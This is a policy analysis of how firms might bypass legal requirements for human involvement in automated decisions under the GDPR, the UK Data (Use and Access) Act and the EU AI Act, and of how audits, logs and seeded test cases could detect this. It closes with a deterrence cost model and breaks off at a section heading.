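# Can Audits Stop Firms from Bypassing Human-Involvement Requirements?

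## What the rules require and four ways around them

A human-involvement requirement is a legal rule that a person must take part in a decision made with an automated system, or be able to overrule it. Legislators have written these rules for decisions that seriously affect people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or cover for medical treatment. Firms often buy automated systems to reduce the labour these rules require, so a firm can save money by keeping a person in the process who does very little. Regulators mostly check for this using documents, logs and audits.

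In an invented but ordinary case, a retailer advertises warehouse jobs, and its software scores every applicant and marks 3,600 of them for rejection. A recruiter clicks "approve" on each name and finishes the list in two hours, spending two seconds per applicant. The rejection emails go out, and the system's log now holds a recruiter's name, a time and an approval for every one of them. An auditor who read only the log would conclude that a person took part in those decisions. An applicant who had watched the recruiter would probably disagree, and the law in several places now supports the applicant's view. Can an auditor distinguish approvals like these from real human involvement?

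British recruitment seems to come close to this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, collected evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), concluded that many employers who automate parts of hiring are probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers volunteered, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole economy, though firms that knew they were breaking the rules would have been unlikely to volunteer.

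### Two kinds of rule

Human-involvement requirements differ in what happens when no person takes part in a decision. What one might call a trigger rule then imposes restrictions or safeguards. An oversight duty requires the firm to ensure that someone can supervise and override the system, however it reaches its decisions.

The best-known trigger rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right. A firm may still fully automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by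 EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, distinguishes two points at which Article 22 involves a person. Human review before a decision keeps that decision outside the article's prohibition. When one of the exceptions to the prohibition applies, the affected person can demand a review afterwards. Article 22 does not specify what either reviewer must do. Levitina reports that European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they do not count merely passing on the automated result as human involvement.

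The UK has put that idea into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can declare by regulation that particular cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

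The same Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. A British firm may now fully automate most significant decisions as long as it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain, mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A British employer that admits to automating must therefore provide these four safeguards, while a German one may face a ban. This gives the British employer less reason to pretend that a person decided, though pretending would still save it the cost of informing and hearing thousands of rejected applicants.

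*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the fullest account of what a meaningful reviewer does. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should do this for every decision, before the firm applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because no person is involved in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement either. In one ICO example that passes, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness. The retailer's recruiter would fail, whatever their authority, because nobody can weigh an application in two seconds. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so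 the final text may differ.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a looser test for the intelligence services, which shows how much the wording matters. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The recruiter had that opportunity 3,600 times, so those decisions would not count as entirely automated.

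The EU text may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws that would have weakened Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. But the data protection part of the package was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, when EDRi published *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*.

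Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main example of an oversight duty. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment and credit-scoring tools. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text as of July 2026. The provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. The deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns people to oversee it. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough.

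Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve individual decisions, except in remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law may exempt police and border authorities. Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet, so any account of how firms will respond to it is a forecast. An amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws listed in Annex I.

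### Gates and switches

Trigger rules and oversight duties give the person different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stalls, the person is "in the loop", a constitutive part of the decision, and works like a gate. If the system keeps producing decisions that the person could have prevented or changed, the person is "on the loop", in a corrective role, and works like a switch. Software that waits for a supervisor's approval has a gate, while software that acts unless the supervisor objects within thirty seconds has a switch, though the two screens might look almost identical.

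This test depends only on the reviewer's causal position, so a rubber-stamper passes it. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, which puts the retailer's recruiter fully in the loop because no rejection goes out without the recruiter's click. They argue that a perfunctory gate can meet the wording of Article 22, and that a well-prepared supervisor with a working switch may protect people better. Their view of the law seems too pessimistic, since data protection authorities on both sides of the Channel now examine what the reviewer did before clicking, but it roughly matches what an auditor will find in a log.

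The timing of supervision matters as much as the supervisor's position. A supervisor who reviews decisions after they take effect can adjust the system for future cases but cannot help applicants it has already rejected. If the firm holds decisions back until the supervisor has reviewed the batch, every outcome can still be changed, and Baum and Laux treat this as live supervision with a delay.

They acknowledge that whether someone counts as a gate also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic. Similarly, in hiring, the manager who interviews the finalists is a gate in the process of choosing whom to hire, but the process of rejecting a particular applicant may involve no person. A firm that can define the process as it likes can therefore choose whether the process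 includes a person.

### The four forms of bypass

In this report, bypass means any way of gaining the savings of full automation while a human-involvement requirement applies or was meant to apply. It takes four forms.

- Omission: the firm leaves the person out of the decision altogether. An insurer's system denies claims and posts the letters, and no employee sees either.
- Scope avoidance: the firm describes the tool or process so that the rule does not apply to it. A lender calls a credit score "one input among several" although a low score nearly always means refusal.
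- Nominal review, also called rubber-stamping: a person signs off without exercising judgement, like the recruiter with two seconds per name.
- Record shaping: the firm writes, selects or alters records so that they show more involvement than took place. A manager pastes the same sentence of reasons into hundreds of files after the decisions have gone out.

Firms can combine these, and the pasted sentence is most useful to a firm that already relies on nominal review.

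Trigger rules mainly invite nominal review and scope avoidance, because a firm escapes the burdens if a person appears to have made the decision or the tool appears not to have made it. *OQ v Land Hessen* illustrates scope avoidance. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and the CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would make it possible to circumvent the article. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves a similar opening, since it covers a tool only if the output weighs heavily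 enough in the decision.

Under trigger rules, a firm can often lawfully omit the person if one of the exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards. Omission becomes a bypass when the firm automates the decision without disclosing that it has done so.

Having someone click "approve" does not get a firm out of an oversight duty, because the duty applies whether or not anyone approves the output. The firm has to show that it has trained people, an override and a stop button. An easy way around the duty is to supply all of these but give the overseer too many screens to watch, which amounts to nominal review of a whole system. Record shaping is also easy, because an overseer who watches closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same empty override log as one who never looks. A firm can therefore fill the file with training certificates and procedures without including anything false. Firms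 can also practice scope avoidance by arguing that a system is not high-risk, or omission by leaving the oversight post unfilled.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for talk of a "human in the loop" that flatters a system and leaves out what the human does. The word describes how firms advertise their systems more than how they make decisions, since a firm can rubber-stamp decisions without ever boasting about its reviewers. But the paper also points to the incentive behind humanwashing. If the law protects people only from solely automated decisions, adding a human in name only removes that protection.

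### What the person is for

Legislators want a person involved for several reasons, and bypassing the requirement undermines some of them more than others. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists corrective roles (catching errors, adjusting to unusual situations and countering bias) as well as roles such as resilience, justification, dignity and accountability.

Omission and nominal review are about equally bad for catching errors, because no one looks for them in either case. The loss depends on how good honest review would have been, which is less certain than the laws assume. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. If catching errors were the only aim, some bypassing might do applicants little harm.

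The effects on accountability are different. Open omission leaves the firm clearly answerable for what its system did. Nominal review puts a junior employee's name on the decision, and that employee may be blamed for something they had no time to influence. Record shaping harms accountability most, because it spoils the evidence needed to hold the firm to account later.

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes dignity as meaning that nobody should become the mere object of a machine decision. If a British employer openly uses software to reject an applicant, the applicant can still ask for a human being and be heard. Scope avoidance, where the employer claims that the software only advises, is worse for the applicant than open automation because the applicant loses that chance and probably never learns it existed.

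### What an audit is

An audit is a planned examination of a firm's records and practices against criteria fixed in advance, ending in a report on how well they match. In an audit-based compliance regime, firms show compliance mainly through audited records, such as reviewer logs and impact assessments. The auditor may work for the firm itself. The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, whom Levitina describes as an internal monitor able to scrutinise how the firm's reviewers work. The firm may also hire an outside auditor, who is more independent but still depends on the firm for the fee. A regulator can also do the audit. It has more independence and legal powers, but usually far more firms to examine than its staff can cover.

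An investigation after a complaint starts with one person's outcome and works backwards to how it came about. *OQ v Land Hessen* began when the woman complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. An audit can find failures that nobody has complained about, because the auditor chooses which decisions to sample. An investigator can examine a single case more closely, but only if somebody suspects that something went wrong.

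That suspicion is less likely when a firm bypasses the requirement. Firms must give people specific information about automated decisions that fall under Article 22, but a firm that claims a person decided may withhold it. Levitina argues that non-compliance is effectively impossible to detect without this information. SCHUFA told the woman her score but cited trade secrecy when she asked how it weighed the factors behind the score. The CJEU observed that a lender in such a case generally does not have that information.

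The ICO found the problem in recruitment by talking to employers about how they used their tools, in work it described as "not an audit or investigation". Most of the employers wrongly believed that a person was deciding, and their records would presumably have contained the same mistake.

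## How compliance is documented and checked

A firm's records can be wrong even when it keeps them honestly. One way to assess a record as evidence of human involvement is to ask how different it would have looked if nobody had exercised any judgement. A certificate showing that a recruiter attended a course would look the same either way, but the times at which the recruiter opened and closed each application would probably differ.

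### The AI Act's paper trail

The AI Act requires more documentation of human oversight than the EU or UK GDPR. The provider produces most of it before any overseer has seen a case.

| Record | Who writes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Provider | During design, then throughout the system's life | Whoever assesses the system; authorities on request |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Before sale, with later updates | Whoever assesses the system; authorities on request |
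| Instructions for use | Provider | Before sale | Deployer |
| Declaration of conformity | Provider | After the assessment | Authorities |
| Automatic logs | The system | Whenever it runs | Deployer; authorities on request |
| Assignment and training of overseers | Deployer | Before and during use | Deployer's managers; authorities on request |

In the risk management file, the provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overseers approving everything is an easily foreseeable misuse, so a vendor of recruitment software should record what it has done to address it.

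The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum content of the technical documentation. The provider must assess which oversight measures the system needs under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. It must also include the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other technical requirements, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Oversight is one of those other requirements, so an authority could read this as a demand for tests on reviewers. The wording doesn't require that reading, though, and a provider could probably complete every section without watching anyone use the system.

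The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare on human oversight. Nearly all are requirement documents, manuals or governance procedures. One is a manual for a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether reviewers notice, but the list has no entry for the results of these tests.

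### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's technical requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives three routes, depending on the system.

- For recruitment, credit scoring and nearly everything else in Annex III, the provider assesses itself. This covers points 2 to 8 of the annex, which also include education, law enforcement, migration and justice. No outside body takes part.
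- For biometric systems (point 1), the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. If the police or the immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.
- For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which may or may not involve an outside body.

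The 2026 amendments to the AI Act clarify that adding an AI component to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. But a manufacturer that wants to assess itself must have applied standards covering the Act's requirements as well as those of the product law.

A vendor of hiring software therefore assesses its own compliance. The Commission can require outside assessment for the systems in points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the work.

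Outside assessment would probably do less about bypass than one might expect. The assessor checks before sale whether a person could oversee the product effectively, but bypass happens later, when the deployer uses it. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification of the system. A deployer that cuts its reviewing team from six people to one has not modified the system, so no one has to repeat the assessment.

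### What the deployer keeps

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents. The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many cases each overseer handles.

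The deployer must also inform people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. This closes part of a gap in the GDPR, under which a firm may withhold information about automated decisions if it claims a person decided. That claim doesn't exempt a deployer from this duty, which also covers systems that only assist. A rejected applicant will learn that software was involved, but not how long anyone spent reviewing the result.

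High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so other high-risk systems can probably comply without recording how long a reviewer had a case open.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time complaints take. In *OQ v Land Hessen* the data protection authority took about twenty months just to reject the complaint. A deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have been free to delete the relevant entries more than a year before the rejection.

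Nobody routinely reads these records. Police who use face recognition to find a suspect in recorded footage must document each use in the police file and send annual reports to the authorities. Employers have no such duty, and their logs stay on their own or their vendors' servers until an authority asks for them.

The 2026 amendments spell out the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a firm to retain data. Questioning staff may be the most useful, since a recruiter can say how the work was really done. But the AI Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It supervises deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider, so a retailer that buys its hiring software from another company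 will answer to a national authority.

### The new dates and the missing standards

AKOS reported that the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 to recruitment and the other Annex III uses, and from August 2028 to products. These dates match the text that the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Otherwise, the duties would have applied to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026.

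The amending act also has lenient rules for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that design, and the high-risk duties apply only once the design changes significantly. A retailer could buy a screening tool in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of age. A provider that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason to launch early and change little, although vendors that keep rebuilding their models will find that hard.

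Legislators also softened the general duty to train staff. Firms must take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate requirement that overseers be competent and trained still applies.

One official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A harmonised standard is a specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. AESIA described it as still under development in December 2025, and in July 2026 the amending act still cited the delayed availability of standards. An international draft is further from having legal effect in the EU. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) mention it in *How to Test for Compliance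 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* as ISO/IEC CD 42105, where "CD" stands for committee draft, an early stage in the ISO process.

When a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, it must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. A recruitment vendor would then choose the criteria for good oversight and judge itself against them. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any implementation could count as compliant. Biometric providers, however, cannot assess themselves until standards or substitutes exist, and must use a notified body in the meantime.

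The Commission must also issue guidance, including a template, on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment duties begin.

### What the ICO asks firms to record

British law has no equivalent of the conformity assessment for hiring tools. The firm decides for itself whether its reviewers' involvement was meaningful, and must be able to show this if the ICO asks. *Automated decision making*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, reports that the draft stresses clear records.

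To prove that its reviewers met the ICO's conditions for meaningful involvement, a firm would need records of when each review took place, when the decision took effect, and what the reviewer opened, along with training records and a written statement of the reviewer's authority. Software can log the first three as they happen, but a manager can write the training records and the statement of authority at any time, including shortly before an audit.

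The ICO does not count spot checks as human involvement because they leave the unchecked decisions solely automated. Auditors may still sample decisions, because they are checking whether reviewers generally do their job, not providing the required involvement themselves. A firm that prefers to check one case in twenty can usually do so lawfully by treating the decisions as automated, giving applicants the four safeguards, and keeping the spot checks as quality control.

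The ICO published the guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, and the ICO will withdraw the previous version once the new one is final. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final text later in 2026, before the code. Until the final text is published, firms have only the draft to work from.

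### Documents

The records these rules produce fall into three grades, by how hard they are to fake. Policies, training certificates, impact assessments and governance charts are the easiest for a firm to write and for an auditor to read. Langer and colleagues give examples of checklist items that an auditor might tick off using these documents: the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button.

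Documents can expose careless omissions, such as when no one is named for the oversight role or a process chart shows rejections going out with no review step. They are also the main evidence of scope avoidance. A provider that believes its Annex III tool falls under an exception to the high-risk category must write down its reasoning before selling the tool, and an authority can ask to see it. The provider must also enter the tool in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. An auditor can compare the reasoning with the vendor's sales material, which may promise customers that they will never have to read a CV again.

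Auditors can learn very little about nominal review from documents unless the firm wrote them for a purpose other than showing compliance. Reviewing the retailer's 3,600 applicants for five minutes each would take 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. If the staff rota shows one recruiter on duty for one afternoon, the auditor can tell without reading the review policy that the applicants didn't get that much time. Rotas, budgets and invoices are harder to tailor for an audit than policies because other people in the firm rely on their accuracy.

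A firm can make the rest of the file look compliant by writing it well. Langer and colleagues point out that audits are especially weak when they rely on justifications written after the event, since a firm can then present any arrangement as the best one possible. Firms can also describe themselves too favourably without meaning to deceive. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covers every kind of AI use, so it doesn't contradict what the ICO found in recruitment. Still, an auditor who had only such answers would have little reason to look further.

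### Logs

Logs are harder to fake because software writes them during the work. AESIA advises having the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person took. An auditor can then calculate how often the reviewer overrode the system and, if the log includes times, how long each case took.

The approvals in the retailer's log are two seconds apart, which is strong evidence of nominal review, though no single entry looks suspicious. Timings can also reveal omission, if a rejection email went out before anyone approved it, and record shaping, if someone entered the reasons for hundreds of decisions a week after the letters went out. Logs help less with scope avoidance, since a firm that denies the rule applies may not keep any. Where logs exist, they show how closely final decisions follow the score, the kind of fact that decided the SCHUFA case.

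A short review time does not always mean the review was inadequate. A recruiter can confirm in two seconds that an applicant for a lorry-driving job has no licence, so the auditor has to compare the time with what the reviewer had to read. Long times are easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a case open while answering email, or the firm can disable the "approve" button for ninety seconds.

The override rate is even easier to manipulate, and aiming for a target rate can leave applicants worse off than having no reviewer. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 40 of them wrong. A careful reviewer overrides 40 decisions, of which 30 were wrong and 10 were right. This leaves 20 wrong decisions, made up of 10 that the reviewer missed and 10 that the reviewer wrongly overrode. Now suppose a firm has learned that auditors like to see an override rate of about 4%, and its reviewer overrides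 40 decisions at random. The log shows the same 4% override rate as the careful reviewer's, but on average fewer than two of the overridden decisions were wrong. The reviewer therefore overturns about 38 good decisions and leaves about 38 bad ones in place, for a total of about 77 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if there had been no reviewer.

An auditor can tell a careful reviewer from an arbitrary one with little effort by having someone else decide the 40 overridden cases afresh, without seeing the system's or the reviewer's decisions. If this second person decides correctly, they would agree with about 30 of the careful reviewer's overrides but only one or two of the arbitrary reviewer's. A firm could respond by overriding only borderline cases, where either answer is defensible. Re-deciding the overrides also does not uncover errors that the reviewer let through. To find those, an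 auditor needs cases where the right answer is already known.

### Tests

A seeded test case is a case with a known error that someone places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The best-known example in use is threat image projection, airport software that adds a fictional picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and the bag can move on; otherwise, it reports the miss. It records the result either way, so the airport builds up a detection rate for each screener from ordinary shifts. Security authorities have good reason to keep these rates secret, since they would interest attackers.

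Testing screeners with fictional bombs measures whether they are paying attention, while a time log gives only indirect evidence. It may also improve their attention, since most screeners will never see a real bomb and would otherwise have little to find.

Auditors need only a few seeded cases to detect nominal review, but many more to rank honest reviewers. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of planted errors. The chance of that reviewer missing five in a row is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, so five planted cases are enough to expose someone who never looks. Even with 50 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% for the true catch rate.

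In hiring, unlike in baggage screening, whether a decision is an error is often a matter of opinion, because two good recruiters may disagree about a candidate. Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The planted errors therefore have to be blatant, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a qualification listed at the top of the CV. Catching all of them shows that a reviewer is paying attention, but not necessarily that the reviewer has sound judgement.

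AESIA wants providers to offer the forced error mode only in test environments, because a mistake planted during live use could lead to a real one. In one of its examples, an insulin pump's software proposes a wrong dose, which the doctor has to spot and correct. This objection to live testing is convincing when a real patient is involved, but much weaker for hiring, where the tester can invent the applicant and block the rejection email.

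Keeping the tests out of live work also has a drawback. Reviewers who know they are being tested will look for errors, so the results show what they can do rather than what they usually do. The retailer's recruiter might catch every mistake in a training session and go back to spending two seconds per name the next morning. AESIA suggests analysing the reviewers' responses to judge their ability to supervise the system, which would at least identify people who can't do the job at all.

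Seeded cases can also catch some record shaping. If an invented application contains a glaring error, and its file records that a reviewer read it in full and agreed with the system, either the record is false or the reviewer is not competent. Seeded cases can't expose scope avoidance, because a firm that denies having a review duty may have no review queue to plant them in.

Firms can game these tests mainly by finding out which cases are planted. A manager may tip off the team, or the invented applicants may all have the same style of email address. The firm can also write easy cases or put its best reviewers on duty during the audit week. An outside auditor can prevent most of this by writing the cases and placing them at unannounced times, though somebody at the firm or its vendor usually has to load them into the system and will know which they are.

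### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues place regulators' options on a continuum. At one end, auditors turn Article 14 into a checklist and tick off the items. At the other, researchers observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and correct the decision accurately. Researchers can also run controlled trials that compare ways of organising oversight, for example by giving two groups of reviewers different explanations of the same output.

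Checklists are cheap, but they can certify oversight that doesn't work. It is also hard to decide when a checklist is complete, because an auditor could always add more items on the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they are expensive and need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. Their results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and a firm might have to repeat them whenever the software or the staff changes. A single study often can't support a strong conclusion.

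They suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, which would be run only if the checklist gives an unclear result. This rule seems to test the wrong firms. A firm that relies on nominal review has a strong incentive to make its checklist result clear, and the retailer could do so by putting its recruiter through a short course. An honest firm that admits doubts about its training would face the experiment.

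Logs would make a better trigger for seeded-case tests because they cost little to analyse once recorded. An auditor could reserve seeded cases for firms whose review times are implausibly short or whose overrides prove unjustified when rechecked. Some firms would still pass by faking both, but they would have to pay people to sit in front of open cases, which would use up part of the savings that made bypass attractive.

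Langer and colleagues also worry that small businesses, which lack compliance departments, may put off using AI because they can't tell what the law expects. Seeded cases help somewhat, since a firm with one recruiter couldn't run a controlled trial but could handle five invented applications a year.

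## When bypassing human review pays

Whether bypassing human review pays depends on how much the firm saves, how much it costs to fake review times, and how likely a regulator is to detect the faking. A small cost model combines these three factors.

Suppose a firm decides N cases a year. Real review costs g per case, or gN a year. Nominal review costs n per case for the click, or nN a year, plus an expected fine of p1·F, where F is the fine and p1 is the probability that a regulator finds and proves nominal review in a given year. Omission needs no reviewers, so it costs only the expected fine p0·F, where p0 is the detection probability for omission. The firm in this model cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, so it picks the cheapest of the three.

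### A worked example

A hypothetical firm handles 100,000 job applications a year and pays its reviewers €36 an hour. Ten minutes of real review costs €6, and a ten-second approval costs €0.10. The fine is €5 million for either form of bypass, and the regulator has a 2% chance of proving nominal review.

| Option | Annual cost | If p0 is 2% | If p0 is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | gN | €600,000 | €600,000 |
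| Nominal review | nN + p1·F | €110,000 | €110,000 |
| Omission | p0·F | €100,000 | €2,500,000 |

When the regulator is equally unlikely to prove either form of bypassing, the firm leaves the person out, because the clicks would cost €10,000 without making it harder to prove.

Now the regulator starts a paperwork audit, which checks that every rejection has a named reviewer and a recorded approval. This raises p0 to 50% and makes omission far too expensive, so the firm pays someone to click through approvals for about 280 hours a year. The audit statistics improve greatly because nearly every decision now has a named reviewer, but the applicants are no better off.

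Most of that increase in p0 was unnecessary. The firm stops omitting review as soon as p0 exceeds p1 + nN/F, which is 2.2% here, and raising p0 further to 50% doesn't change its choice again. The audit does create a log, and a reviewer whom an investigator can question, so it may make nominal review easier to prove later.

To get real review, the regulator must make the expected fine larger than the €590,000 the firm saves by clicking. With a €5 million fine, p1 must exceed 11.8%. If p1 stays at 2%, the fine must exceed €29.5 million.

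The probability p1 is the chance that the regulator audits the firm multiplied by the chance that the audit exposes nominal review. A regulator that audits half of all firms every year with a method that exposes nominal review 4% of the time gets a p1 of 2%. If it used seeded test cases that expose nominal review 90% of the time, it could make real review the cheapest choice by auditing a little over 13% of firms. That is roughly a quarter as many audits, though each would take more work.

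Faking a review adds to n. If auditors check review times and the firm makes its staff sit in front of each case for ninety seconds, this costs €0.90 per case and lowers the required p1 only from 11.8% to 10.2%. Five idle minutes per case would lower it to 6%, but the firm loses much less if reviewers can answer email while the case is open. A firm can also profit from making its records look better. With a €5 million fine, it should be willing to spend up to €50,000 a year on better-looking files for each percentage point they take off p1.

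British firms may also automate most significant decisions openly if they inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. If the notices cost almost nothing and each request takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, open automation is cheaper than nominal review unless more than about 18% of applicants ask for a person. If each request takes half an hour, the limit is about 6%. A lawful option that costs less than cheating probably deters nominal review more than a moderately higher fine would, although applicants who don't ask still get no human reviewer.

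### Why size matters

A fixed fine becomes less of a deterrent as the number of cases grows, because the firm saves more by bypassing review. At one million cases, the firm saves €5.9 million a year by clicking instead of doing real review, so bypass would still be cheaper even if the regulator were certain to fine it €5 million every year.

A firm with 10,000 cases, by contrast, saves only €59,000 by bypassing review and faces an expected fine of €100,000, so it reviews properly. With a €5 million fine and a 2% detection probability, bypassing pays above about 17,000 cases. The same law and enforcement therefore lead small firms to review honestly and large firms to rubber-stamp. Large firms may be easier to catch, since they have more applicants who might complain and more employees who might talk, but a €5 million fine would not deter a firm with a million cases even if detection were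 certain.

If firms are fined per decision, the fine needed to deter bypassing does not depend on how many cases they handle. With a fine of f per case, the firm compares an expected fine of p1·f·N with a saving of (g − n)N, and N cancels out. The fine per decision has to exceed (g − n)/p1 = €5.90/0.02 = €295. That is 49 times the cost of reviewing the case properly, and for a firm with a million cases the total is €295 million. A fine set as a share of turnover is a rougher substitute, because a supermarket chain and a machine maker with equal turnover may have very different numbers of applicants.

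### Becker on deterrence

The economist Gary Becker brought the method of weighing a saving against an expected punishment to the study of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits and need not have unusual motives.

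Raising either p or f reduces offences. Only their product matters to someone indifferent to risk, so an 11.8% chance of a €5 million fine and a 2% chance of a €29.5 million fine deter the invented firm equally. The second costs the state less, because detection takes auditors' time, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker therefore finds that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a very low p and a very high f.

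Becker adds that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment, and people who like risk respond more to its probability. A large company that can absorb a fine is probably close to indifferent between the two, while the owner of a small recruitment agency who could lose everything is not. Becker also notes that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. A court might well find a €29.5 million fine for saving €590,000 disproportionate. If the regulator could then prove its case only half as often, the expected fine would fall to €295,000, which is less than the firm saves, and the firm would go back to bypassing review.

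In Becker's model, how often a person commits one offence also depends on the probabilities and punishments attached to competing offences. Omission and nominal review are close substitutes, so a regulator that measures its success by the decline in omission will see a large effect, but most of it will come from firms switching to nominal review.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom on measuring one task out of two

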